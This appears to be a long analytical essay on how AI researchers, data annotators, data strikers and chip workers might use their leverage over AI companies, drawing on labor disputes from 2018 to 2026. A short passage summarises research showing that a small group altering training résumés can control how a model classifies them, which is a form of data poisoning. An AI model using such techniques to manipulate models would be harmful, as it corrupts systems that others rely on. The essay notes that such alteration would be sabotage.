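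The more damage a refusal does, the more reason the government has to stop it. Moody cites George W. Bush's use of the Taft-Hartley Act against American dockworkers in 2002 and the Biden administration's intervention to prevent a railroad strike. Fox-Hodess argues that allies can protect a group in this position by making repression politically damaging for the government. In Chile, students publicized the dockworkers' case after police arrested and beat people on the picket lines, and the dockworkers held solidarity strikes for the students in return.

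The formula counts the refusers' losses only in money, but people may accept those losses out of loyalty to one another. Chun and colleagues write that economists have neglected this motive. In their model, solidarity makes a strike more likely to succeed, and the strike can lead more workers to identify with the union.

Solidarity is hard to measure. According to *Power resource theory revisited*, researchers typically rely on crude indicators such as the share of workers in unions. That share can be misleading. Analysts cited in Cyprus Mail's *Low-paid workers feel they cannot afford to strike* (2025) considered strikes less effective in Italy than in Germany, France and the United States, which all have far lower union membership.

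Finally, groups can win concessions for reasons other than the harm they could do. Wright argues that growing worker organization hurts employers' interests at first but can help them beyond a certain level, for example because workers with secure jobs are more willing to accept new technology. An employer who expects such benefits has a reason to make concessions even without a strike threat.

### Where the refused work goes

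A refusal can be expensive for one company without changing the pace of AI development, because the work may move to other companies. How many people need to join a refusal depends on what they want it to achieve.

Campaigners who want to change one contract need to win over only the people it depends on. Google's employees could persuade their company to give up Project Maven without persuading anyone at another company, but the Pentagon could still look for a different contractor.

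Raising costs for the whole industry takes more refusals, enough to make companies use worse or more expensive alternatives. If many counties with good power connections turned away data centers, developers would have to build longer lines or pay more for the remaining sites. Some projects would no longer be worth building, but most might go ahead.

Slowing the whole field requires either very broad participation or a refusal at a chokepoint, meaning a step that many later steps need and few suppliers can perform. If ten suppliers each produce 10 units a month and could each produce one more, a refusal by one of them cuts total output by only 1%, because the other nine make up nine of the ten missing units. If three refuse, the remaining seven can make up only seven of the thirty missing, and output falls by 23%. If there is only one supplier, its refusal stops all production. But a long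 refusal in any of these cases gives other companies time and a reason to add capacity.

Moving work elsewhere can create new leverage in the places that receive it. Silver found that when manufacturers moved to countries with cheaper labor, workers in the places they left were weakened, but strong new labor movements emerged in countries such as Brazil, South Africa and South Korea. Those movements took years to develop, so this is little help to people who want to stop a project now.

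Actors who withhold cooperation can also try to block the alternatives before anyone uses them. Fox-Hodess writes that when Lisbon's dockworkers fought an attempt to bring in non-union competition, dockworkers in Spain threatened to boycott ships leaving Lisbon. This was an international version of Emerson's coalition, and the Portuguese dockworkers won that phase of their dispute.

### "Someone else will do it"

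A common objection to refusing work on moral grounds is that less scrupulous people will do it instead. If the most careful researchers turn down a dangerous project, the employer may replace them with people who worry less, and the project would go ahead with fewer insiders who might object. In a well-known 1973 example, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job researching them. If George declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly.

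The force of this objection depends partly on the job. Finding a replacement takes time and money, and the replacement may be less capable, so a refusal can slow the work even if someone else eventually does it. An employee who stays can make the project safer only if managers listen, and meanwhile the employee's work advances the project. The decision depends on whether leaving would set the project back more than staying would improve it.

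The objection also applies only to one person refusing alone. Suppose 100 specialists could do the work and the employer needs 20 of them. One refusal would change nothing, because 99 others remain, but if 81 refuse, the employer can't staff the project. If each specialist considers only their own refusal, a group that could stop the work never does. Early refusals might matter mostly because they encourage others to join. But if most of the 100 live in other countries or don't share the concern, the employer will still find its 20.

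Williams used George's case to argue that people have reason to refuse work that violates their deepest commitments, even when refusing makes the overall result slightly worse. That argument may justify George's refusal, but it doesn't give him leverage over the laboratory.

An estimate of a group's leverage therefore needs answers to six questions:

- What does the group supply, and who depends on it?
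- How soon would the target feel its absence?
- Who could replace it, how quickly and at what cost? The replacement may be another worker, another place or, increasingly, software.
- Can its members act together, and would the law and their allies help them or get in their way?
- How long could they hold out?
- What do they want? A group seeking better pay or an end to one contract may be able to win alone, while one that hopes to slow the whole field has to stop others from taking over the work.

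## AI researchers and engineers

Frontier developers compete for the small number of people who know how to train the most capable models, which gives those people unusual marketplace bargaining power. Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that they can command billion-dollar pay packages. Offers from rivals also make their threats to leave credible.

This power is very unequal, even among researchers. Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he recalls deciding that Google wouldn't care if 100 random research engineers quit, because each team depends on a few stars who are hard to replace. He thought ten of those stars might be enough to change a contract, or perhaps Jeff Dean alone, who is Google's chief scientist and co-leads its work on Gemini, the company's main AI model.

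Researchers also have knowledge that nobody has written down. People building a model know which experiments failed, which settings make a training run unstable and why a colleague wrote some code in an odd way. An equally talented newcomer needs time to learn all this. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) adds that a model may be out of date before a new hire has learned to work on it, and reports that DeepMind hasn't laid anyone off in years because it worries about losing staff.

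Researchers' ability to stop a company's work quickly is less certain. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind engineer, told Steinhorn that the companies can't withstand strikes because Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance. That is probably true of strikes by the engineers who keep the services running. A strike by researchers would take longer to harm the company, because customers could keep using the current model. The harm would come mainly when a rival released a better one.

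### What holds them back

Developers pay their researchers partly in stock, usually in installments over several years, so researchers who leave early give up the rest. Employers can also raise pay to keep people. Lovely notes that when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google increased salaries and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

Turner expected money to split any group of senior employees who threatened to resign together. Google could offer some of them a $15 million bonus to stay, and the others would lose confidence because they wouldn't know who was still committed. If a threat works only when five people all hold firm, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that it works is about 33%. Turner therefore built his plan around Dean alone.

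Belief in a company's mission can also discourage refusal. A researcher who thinks their employer is more careful than its rivals may expect that leaving would make things worse. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff are especially devoted to their founder. But this is a competitor's impression, and the same person said that some people at Anthropic were beginning to support the idea of organizing.

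Some companies have restricted what former employees may say. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage that Willison reproduces, described an exit agreement that barred former OpenAI staff from ever criticizing the company. Anyone who refused to sign could lose stock they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped these terms after the report.

Immigration rules add another risk for foreign workers who protest. In the United States, an employer sponsors a skilled worker's H-1B visa, and a worker who loses the job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A famous scientist with several offers can find a new sponsor much more easily than a junior engineer just fired for protesting.

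Researchers who refuse to work on a single contract may also withhold very little. A military customer, for example, buys access to a model that the staff have already built, so researchers who turn down military work have often contributed to it anyway.

### Protests from 2018 to 2026

Google's employees had their clearest success with Project Maven, the Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. In 2018 they petitioned the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. Thousands signed, and several people resigned, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). Google let the contract expire in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, and Turner credits those principles for Google's decision to drop a bid for a separate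 $10 billion contract. But Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work on Maven, and the Pentagon has reportedly used the system for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

AI workers' most powerful threat to resign was over who should run OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, the company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all, unless the board reinstated Altman and then resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, with a mostly new board.

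OpenAI's staff had advantages that most protesters lack. So many signed the letter that their threat to quit didn't depend on any one person, and Microsoft's offer gave them somewhere to go together. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that the crisis had put at risk, so their stock gave them a reason to sign rather than keep quiet. They were also asking for the company's work to continue under the same leader. The episode shows how much leverage researchers can have when nearly all of them agree, but the staff didn't use it to slow AI development.

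In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California to press Google to leave Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired 50 of the protesters, by Lovely's count, and kept the contract. The sit-ins didn't interrupt the service to Israel. Google had also made withdrawal hard by agreeing to a contract that barred it and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies, according to Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*.

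In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government labeled the company a supply chain risk. Employees at other companies tried to stop their employers from agreeing. Turner and a few friends collected about 250 signatures on an internal appeal to Dean. Lovely reports that nearly 1,000 people at Google and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a joint letter against the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. In April more than 600 Google employees signed the broader letter against all classified work. OpenAI still announced a deal with the Pentagon in late February, and Google's became public in late April. According to Turner, the language on weapons and surveillance in Google's contract isn't binding.

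The campaign may have delayed Google's deal. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner quotes a New York Times report from that month in which people familiar with the talks said some officials were reluctant to rely on Google. The officials remembered that it had dropped Maven, and the brief made them worry it might back out again. The 2018 refusal therefore still counted against Google eight years later, though not enough to prevent an agreement.

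The letters gave Google little reason to expect that many people would stop work. Resigning is a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter, and when Turner published his essay that summer, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Conditions had also changed since 2018. Current and former employees told Fortune, Nolan's magazine, that layoffs and cost-cutting across the technology industry had weakened their bargaining power. DeepMind's researchers may have kept more bargaining power, if Steinhorn is right about how much the lab fears losing them.

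### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in Britain have sought to unionize. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting, dates the drive to February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed the promise not to use AI for weapons from its ethics guidelines.

In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition, which would give them the right to bargain collectively with the company. The staff as a whole have not yet voted. After the members' vote, the CWU and a second union, Unite, gave management ten working days to recognize them or agree to mediated talks.

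The workers want Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI and to restore the promise it removed in 2025. They also want an independent ethics oversight body and the right for each employee to refuse a project on moral grounds. That right would protect the employee who used it, but managers could give the work to someone else.

The organizers have also discussed "research strikes". According to a Guardian report that Lovely quotes, participants would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini significantly, but would continue to make minor updates so that managers didn't notice. They would keep their salaries, so they could hold out much longer than ordinary strikers. But secrecy would weaken the threat, because managers might blame slow progress on a bad idea or a shortage of chips, and they couldn't offer concessions to end a strike they didn't know about. Announcing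 the strike would make it easier for participants to bargain, but would also make it easier for managers to punish them.

On May 19 management declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to hold talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The offer gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could extend, and postponed any legal process to force recognition, Reuters reported in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks produced no agreement. John Chadfield, a CWU officer, told WIRED that management had left the matter to personnel staff who treated it as box-ticking. Google said it had listened to the union's supporters and opponents and acted in good faith.

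On November 12 the two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that decides disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they have enough support to trigger a ballot. The same unions had made an earlier application concerning Google UK Limited. The committee published an outcome on that application in November 2025, but in May 2026 Google still had no recognized union in Britain.

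Steinhorn wrote on December 1 that staff would vote soon, and the organizers expect a ballot within months, but neither Steinhorn nor WIRED gave a date. Before a ballot, the committee decides whether to accept an application, and it accepts most, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). Then the employer and the unions try to agree on the bargaining unit, the group of workers the unions would represent. If they can't, the committee decides. The need to define the unit may explain why reports give different numbers of workers. WIRED refers to roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, and Steinhorn to 1,200 employees in the London office.

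Recognition might not give the unions a say in what their members care about most. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind argues that staff may negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over the contracts the company accepts. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. In a statement carried by Alliance News (2026), Google described the request it turned down in May in the same terms. A recognized union could still use its members and funds to press the other demands outside formal bargaining. But its influence would be limited because DeepMind has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe and could move some work away from London.

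Unions may find it easier to recruit members. A new law gives them a right to enter workplaces, and in November Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

### Resigning or staying

Liguori took part in the union drive but resigned before it finished. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. In August 2025 she returned from maternity leave and urged her colleagues to oppose Project Nimbus. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, she stopped work for a time by combining sick leave and holiday. She left in October.

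Liguori's departure mattered little to Google's military customers, since she had been working on power grids, but it had more effect on the company's secrecy rules. She risked a lawsuit by publishing the employment contract for DeepMind researchers, which barred them for life from disparaging the company. Other researchers also protested against the clause. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticized Google after leaving, Breese reports. Google also changed the contracts of new employees, while researchers continued to demand changes to the old ones, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). By December the company was considering amending those too, Steinhorn writes. The military contracts remained in place, but researchers who resign in the future will be freer to give their reasons.

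In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner argues for leaving the company. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had told his biographer that he wanted a seat at the table to help decide safety questions. Turner replies that Hassabis had that seat when Google made the Pentagon deal but got no binding concession from it. Hassabis and Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks that people who stay after their company crosses such a line teach everyone to ignore their next promise.

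Senior researchers' influence over company decisions can also be temporary. In August 2026 Hassabis handed over the daily running of DeepMind, and Dean left Google at about the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell around 5% on the news about Hassabis, which suggests that investors consider such people hard to replace. But Dean left more than three months after the Pentagon deal became public, too late to influence it, and there is no public evidence that he left because of it.

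Scientists have more leverage when they threaten to resign than when they actually do. Before a company signs a contract, it can still change its mind to keep a valued scientist. Once the scientist has left, a concession helps the company only if it persuades others to stay. Leaving also takes supporters out of the workplace. Liguori, for example, won't have a vote in the ballot she worked for. Those who stay can recruit colleagues and vote, but the 2024 firings show that employees who protest can lose their jobs anyway.

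A resignation without a clear demand gives the employer nothing to concede. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published the letter he sent his team when he left. Gizmodo found the letter too vague to show clearly what had worried him.

### Contracts and the pace of development

Employees have had more effect on particular contracts than on the speed of AI development, partly because companies lose less by giving up a contract. Google lost some business from one customer when it left Maven, whereas slowing the development of Gemini would risk Google's position against OpenAI and Anthropic. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct, and had worked by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth. Lovely expects AI workers to have a lot of influence over Pentagon contracts, but not to turn their employers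 away from building systems that could replace human workers.

Employees can also agree more easily about weapons than about the pace of AI development. Someone can oppose autonomous weapons and still be proud of the rest of their work. Employees who demand slower development would be objecting to what they do every day, and a slowdown could reduce the value of their stock. They would also need support at several companies, or rivals would move ahead.

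Even on contracts, employees have a mixed record. Of these disputes, they clearly won only Maven, and Google's employees lost in 2024 and 2026. Turner notes that Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, but he doesn't show that employee pressure caused the decision.

There are some signs that staff may start objecting to the pace of AI development. Biddle describes a wave of AI researchers who have quit because they fear that AI might someday turn against humanity. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about this danger than about military contracts, and that this worry might be enough to start a union movement there. The London organizers hope that OpenAI and Anthropic employees in Britain will follow their example, which could let staff at competing companies act at the same time. Objections to one contract can also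 broaden. Liguori first objected to Project Nimbus, but her resignation letter also condemned the race to deploy AI agents.

The obstacles are large, however. If the most worried researchers resign, those who remain may be more committed to moving fast. In 2023, OpenAI's staff were nearly unanimous in wanting the company to carry on. Organizing across several companies could take years, and Lovely argues that researchers' leverage is already near its peak because their employers are trying to automate AI research.

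## Data annotators and others who supply training data

AI developers need data annotators, but most annotators have much less leverage than researchers. When an annotator stops work, the company that hired them can often give the task to someone else the same day, whereas a developer may need months to replace a leading scientist who resigns.

### The work in 2026

Annotators still label images and mark the better of two answers, but developers increasingly pay for longer and more specialized tasks. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains why. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough for much real work. Programming was an exception because software could run a model's code and check the result, so models could learn by trial and error. No similar check exists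 for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

The article follows a writer it calls Katya, who lost her content-marketing work to AI, then found a job at Mercor, a company that sells training data. She joined several hundred people who invented questions a user might ask a chatbot and wrote an ideal answer to each, with a long list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. Other experts build test tasks, such as a realistic office assignment with its files and an answer key.

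Several companies can stand between the annotator and the developer. Katya first saw the job in an advertisement from a recruiter, Crossing Hurdles, which sent her to Mercor. Managers there called the developer only "the client". Google hires GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, to rate and rewrite its models' answers, and GlobalLogic gets some of its raters from staffing agencies. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters in May 2025. Shannon Wait, an organizer with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimated that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors.

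Pay varies widely. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). GlobalLogic's general raters started at $16 an hour, and its "super raters", who usually have advanced degrees, at $20 or more. Those hired through agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. A 2023 Time investigation found that contractors in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour identifying violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

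### Why necessary work gives little leverage

Annotators have to find one another before they can refuse work together, but people working on the same model may live in different countries and know their colleagues only through a chat channel that the vendor controls. They may also have few other ways to earn a living. James Muldoon, a management researcher who visited annotation centers in Kenya and Uganda, told Jaffe in *The Hidden Human Labor Behind AI* that companies send the work to people without better opportunities. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes how even the better-paid workers include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates in a poor job market. Refusing would be expensive for them, and vendors can recruit many others in the same position.

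The work is also easy to reassign because most annotation tasks, unlike the steps on an assembly line, don't depend on one another. Vendors can bring in new people quickly. Mercor offered Katya a second project on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

Even if annotators manage to act together, they may have nobody to bargain with. Katya didn't know the developer's name, so she could not have taken a demand to it. GlobalLogic's raters know that they work on Google's products, but Google told Fraizer that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. If the raters won a union contract with GlobalLogic, Google could end its contract with the company.

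Vendors can also drop workers without notice. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and canceled it within days, while she was saving for a rental deposit. Some GlobalLogic raters learned they had lost their jobs when their logins failed. Many workers fear retaliation, and most of those in the 凤凰网 article asked for pseudonyms.

Finally, annotators help build their own replacements. According to Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*, internal documents reviewed by WIRED pointed to an effort to automate rating with data from the human raters. After people leave, a company can also keep using what they taught its systems, which *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) calls "expertise capture". Strikers can withhold new ratings but can't take back the old ones. In the formula for harm, past work gives the developer a larger buffer,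 while other annotators and models keep the share it can't replace close to zero.

### Who is harder to replace

Experts in some fields have more marketplace bargaining power. Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But a professional qualification doesn't guarantee high pay. On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed $300 an hour at Surge AI for work in law, medicine and finance, and $24 at Volga Partners for the same broad category. An expert who can move to a better-paying platform has some individual leverage, though a vendor that loses one lawyer can usually hire another.

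Speakers of rare languages may be harder to replace. If only 50 qualified people are available and 40 refuse, a vendor can't easily reassign their work. But their refusal does little harm if the developer expects few customers in that language and can leave it out.

Deadlines can give ordinary annotators leverage, because a developer that needs safety ratings before releasing a model next week has almost no time to replace them. But annotators seldom know the release date, and some don't know which developer they are working for. They might have more leverage when a vendor is struggling to hire. In the summer of 2023, GlobalLogic was taking on up to 20 people a week and still needed staffing agencies. Its raters began organizing only late that year, and by the time their campaign became public, the company was laying people off.

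### Organizing in Kenya

Many Kenyan annotators have worked for the same outsourcing companies as content moderators, who screen violent or abusive posts for social networks. One is Sama, an American company with offices in Nairobi, whose clients have included Meta and OpenAI. Fraizer writes that the workers in the Time investigation, who also handled content for Meta, lost their jobs when they tried to organize. Mathenge recounts in *Data Workers Organizing* that conditions at Sama led moderators to form the African Content Moderators Union in 2023.

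In 2023, a group of moderators that grew to 185 people also sued Meta and its contractors over their dismissal. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the case against Meta could go ahead, even though contractors had employed the moderators. Litigation against Meta was still under way in May 2025. Such a lawsuit can reach the company that hired the contractors, and workers can bring one even after losing their jobs. But it takes years, and a judgment would compensate people for past treatment without giving current workers more power to stop production.

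Annotators have their own organization, the Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to strict secrecy agreements (Koebler, 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*). In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to recruit members. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, had spent eight hours a day labeling pornography before starting a second job writing messages for AI sex chatbots. Koebler found that many of Kenya's data workers still earned only a few dollars a day.

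Some campaigns now cross borders. In April 2025 moderators launched a union alliance covering nine countries. In September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan organizations served formal notice on Teleperformance, accusing its Kenyan subsidiary of violating workers' fundamental rights (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). Teleperformance is a French outsourcing company with more than 400,000 employees worldwide (Martial, *Workers' internationalism in action*, 2026). A French union can put pressure on it at home, where Kenyan employees have little influence. Like the lawsuits, the notice relies on legal pressure and publicity rather than withholding work.

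### Google's contract raters in the United States

GlobalLogic's American raters were better paid than the Kenyans but faced similar problems. Outlook Business's *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that their union had about 60 members in early 2024. On January 21, 2025, members used the company's social channels to send all 1,800 raters a survey on pay and conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours.

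Ricardo Levario, a former teacher and a main organizer, complained to Hitachi, and GlobalLogic fired him the following Monday. Union membership then tripled, Fraizer reports. GlobalLogic also fired Michael Bailey, who had shared a recording of his disciplinary meeting in a private union chat, and a third worker who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties might cost them the right to join the union. American law protects employees who discuss their working conditions, even without a union, as Fortune (2025) notes. But President Trump had removed a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces that law, and the board no longer had enough members to decide cases.

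In April 2025 the raters published a letter demanding fairer pay and more job security. Later that year GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 contractors who had worked on Google's AI products. The company had already cut hundreds of jobs early in the year, so the layoffs don't prove retaliation, but they show how little the raters could do to protect their jobs.

Another group had more legal success. In 2023 the Alphabet Workers Union sought to represent 118 employees of the consulting firm Accenture, some of whom had worked on the answers of Google's chatbot. More than 70% of them learned that July that they would lose their jobs, according to Fortune (2023). An official certified a union election that year for Accenture writers and design analysts, apparently the same group. On April 8, 2026, after the workers had waited more than two years, the labor board ordered Google and Accenture to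 bargain with the union as joint employers (Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026)). Google said it would appeal (Smith's *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling* (2026)). If the order survives, contractors elsewhere could have a stronger claim to bargain directly with the developer.

### An experiment on refusing to share data

Employees in many other industries also supply training data, often without knowing it, when their employers record calls, messages and screens. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) tested whether people would withhold their data if they knew. The March 2026 version of the study, summarized in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, had 971 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Half, chosen at random, watched a video explaining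 that companies can train AI on records of people's work, including their survey answers. The others watched an equivalent video that left this out. In the first group, 41% refused to share their past survey data for $10, compared with 25% in the second.

Because participants were assigned videos at random, the explanation probably caused the difference. Like annotators, many Prolific users earn money from short online tasks. But most of the informed group still took the $10. Each person decided alone and risked only a small payment, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would join a long strike, or whether their refusal would have made any model worse.

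An earlier version of the study, with 1,039 full-time American workers, suggests that competition weakens refusal. The researchers asked participants how much they would charge for a 100-minute survey to help build an AI that answers surveys. People who had seen the explanation asked for $13 more on average than the others. When reminded that the researchers might use someone else's data if the price was too high, they asked for only $4 more. The $13 difference was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence. In the same version, the explanation made people just 3% less willing to share that day's answers.

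The economists also built a model of what happens when a company trains AI on its workers' records. In simplified form, a worker's later wage is

w = γ × (θ − α)

where θ is what the worker produces, α is what the company could produce with the AI instead, and γ is the worker's share of the difference. The wage can't fall below zero. If a worker produces $100 an hour and γ is one half, the wage is $50 without AI. An AI that can produce $60 cuts it to $20. Workers who foresee this have a reason to hide what they know.

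About 70% of the informed participants liked the idea of owning and selling their own work data, but in the model, this arrangement can leave workers worse off than if the AI didn't exist. If two clerks know the same procedure, the company needs records from only one of them, so each clerk's sale weakens the other's position. If they own the records jointly, the company gets nothing unless it reaches a deal with both. Joint ownership is the kind of coalition Emerson described. However, the model assumes that the workers can agree among themselves and that the company has no outside source of the same knowledge.

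### Data strikes and collective changes to data

Writers, artists and internet users can also withhold data. In a data strike, people stop contributing to a service or delete what they have contributed, so that its owner has less to train on. Website owners can block crawlers, the programs that collect pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains and found that restrictions on crawlers had spread quickly within a year. The restrictions covered about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Many of them are only requests, listed in a file on the website, which a crawler can ignore, and they don't remove copies that developers already hold.

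A strike that withheld general text would have to be very large to have much effect, because each additional page improves a model less than the one before. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error was roughly proportional to D^−0.1, where D is the amount of training data. If that relationship holds, losing 10% of the data would raise the error by about 1%, losing half by 7%, and losing 90% by 26%. This calculation assumes that the missing data resemble the rest. If nearly everyone who writes about a rare disease refused, the model could get much worse on that subject while hardly changing elsewhere.

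Smaller groups may have more influence if they change their data instead of withholding it. Hardt and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, trained a language model more than 2,000 times to identify skills from freelancers' résumés. Altering a very small share of the résumés in the same way was enough to control how the model classified résumés with that alteration. This worked best when the alteration was rare in other résumés, because the model then had little other evidence about what it meant. The experiment shows that a small group can steer a model in a narrow case, but it doesn't show that the group could slow the model's development. Changing data also goes beyond refusal, and doing it to damage a model would be sabotage.

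Synthetic data, which models generate, gives developers another way around a strike. It works particularly well in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. It has limits elsewhere. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lost the rarer features of the original data. Later experiments largely avoided this loss by adding synthetic data to the human data instead of replacing it. Developers can therefore get more use out of the text they already have, but they still need outside sources for last week's news or a hospital's latest results.

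People who control such information have more bargaining power, especially if they act through one organization. In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, Prewitt (2025) imagines a country's public hospitals pooling their medical records under a trustee who bargains for all the patients. Like a union, the trustee would sometimes have to overrule members who wanted to make their own deals. Prewitt thinks these records could support an excellent medical model, but that specialized data is unlikely to be critical to the best general models. The hospitals could therefore charge a high price for their records, or withhold them, without delaying a frontier developer's next model.

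## Semiconductor workers

Semiconductor workers have much more leverage than most annotators, because a chip company can't replace them in a day and a long stoppage could cost it billions of dollars. They are also well organized in South Korea, where chip workers at Samsung Electronics won bonuses worth hundreds of thousands of dollars each in May 2026 by threatening to strike. None of their main demands would have limited AI development.

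### Why chip plants are a chokepoint

AI developers depend on TSMC for processors and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory. A customer can't quickly move a processor order to another manufacturer, because each has its own production process and the chip's designers would have to redo much of their work.

The plants run day and night, and some production steps have to follow one another within hours or the wafer's exposed surface deteriorates. A sudden halt can therefore ruin partly finished wafers. In 2018, a power cut of about half an hour at Samsung's Pyeongtaek plant caused losses of roughly 50 billion won, then about $45 million. A strike comes with more warning than a power cut, so managers can hold wafers at safer points in the process. But engineers still have to check and readjust the machines before production returns to normal.

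Other companies can't replace the missing chips quickly unless they have idle machines. A new leading-edge plant usually takes at least two years to build, and engineers then need months to raise the share of chips that work. Even simpler plants are slow to open. Sobhan (2026), in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, reports that Samsung had already begun building a plant in Vietnam to test older kinds of memory chips, but didn't expect to open it until November 2027.

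### Four workforces

The companies that matter most to AI chip production differ greatly in how far their workers have organized.

| Company | Employees | Unions | Strike record |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | More than 80,000 | None in Taiwan | No major strike |
| Samsung | About 78,000 in the chip division | Seven across the company; the largest has 53,595 members | First strike in 2024; called off a larger one in 2026 |
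| SK Hynix | About 35,000 | Several; about 16,000 members of the production unions could vote in 2026 | Settled without a strike in 2025 and 2026 |
| ASML | More than 44,000 | Several Dutch unions | One union called a strike over government policy in July 2026 |

Of all the workers in AI chip production, TSMC's have the most leverage but are the least organized. If they stopped all production for 18 days, the world would lose about 5% of a year's output of leading AI processors, even if the plants restarted at once. They have no union to call a strike, collect a strike fund or negotiate a settlement. The company's founder, Morris Chang, opposed unions, and TSMC pays well by Taiwanese standards.

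A strike at ASML would affect AI more slowly. Chipmakers could keep using the lithography machines they already have, so at first the strike would mainly delay new plants. A strike by the engineers who service installed machines could disrupt chip production sooner.

ASML's unions spent much of 2026 negotiating over job cuts. In June they agreed on terms for employees affected by a plan to cut 1,700 positions (NL Times, *ASML and unions finalize social plan to address 1,700 job cuts*, 2026). In November they walked out of talks because ASML had postponed its reorganization and left redundant employees with less time (Nieuws.nl, *ASML*, 2026). On December 3 the company announced that it would lay off 441 people in the Netherlands, about a third of the 1,400 it had originally expected (Omroep Brabant, *441 ontslagen bij ASML in plaats van de eerder aangekondigde 1400*, 2026). The unions may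 have helped reduce the number of layoffs, but the plan mainly concerned managers, so the dispute didn't test the leverage of the people who build the machines.

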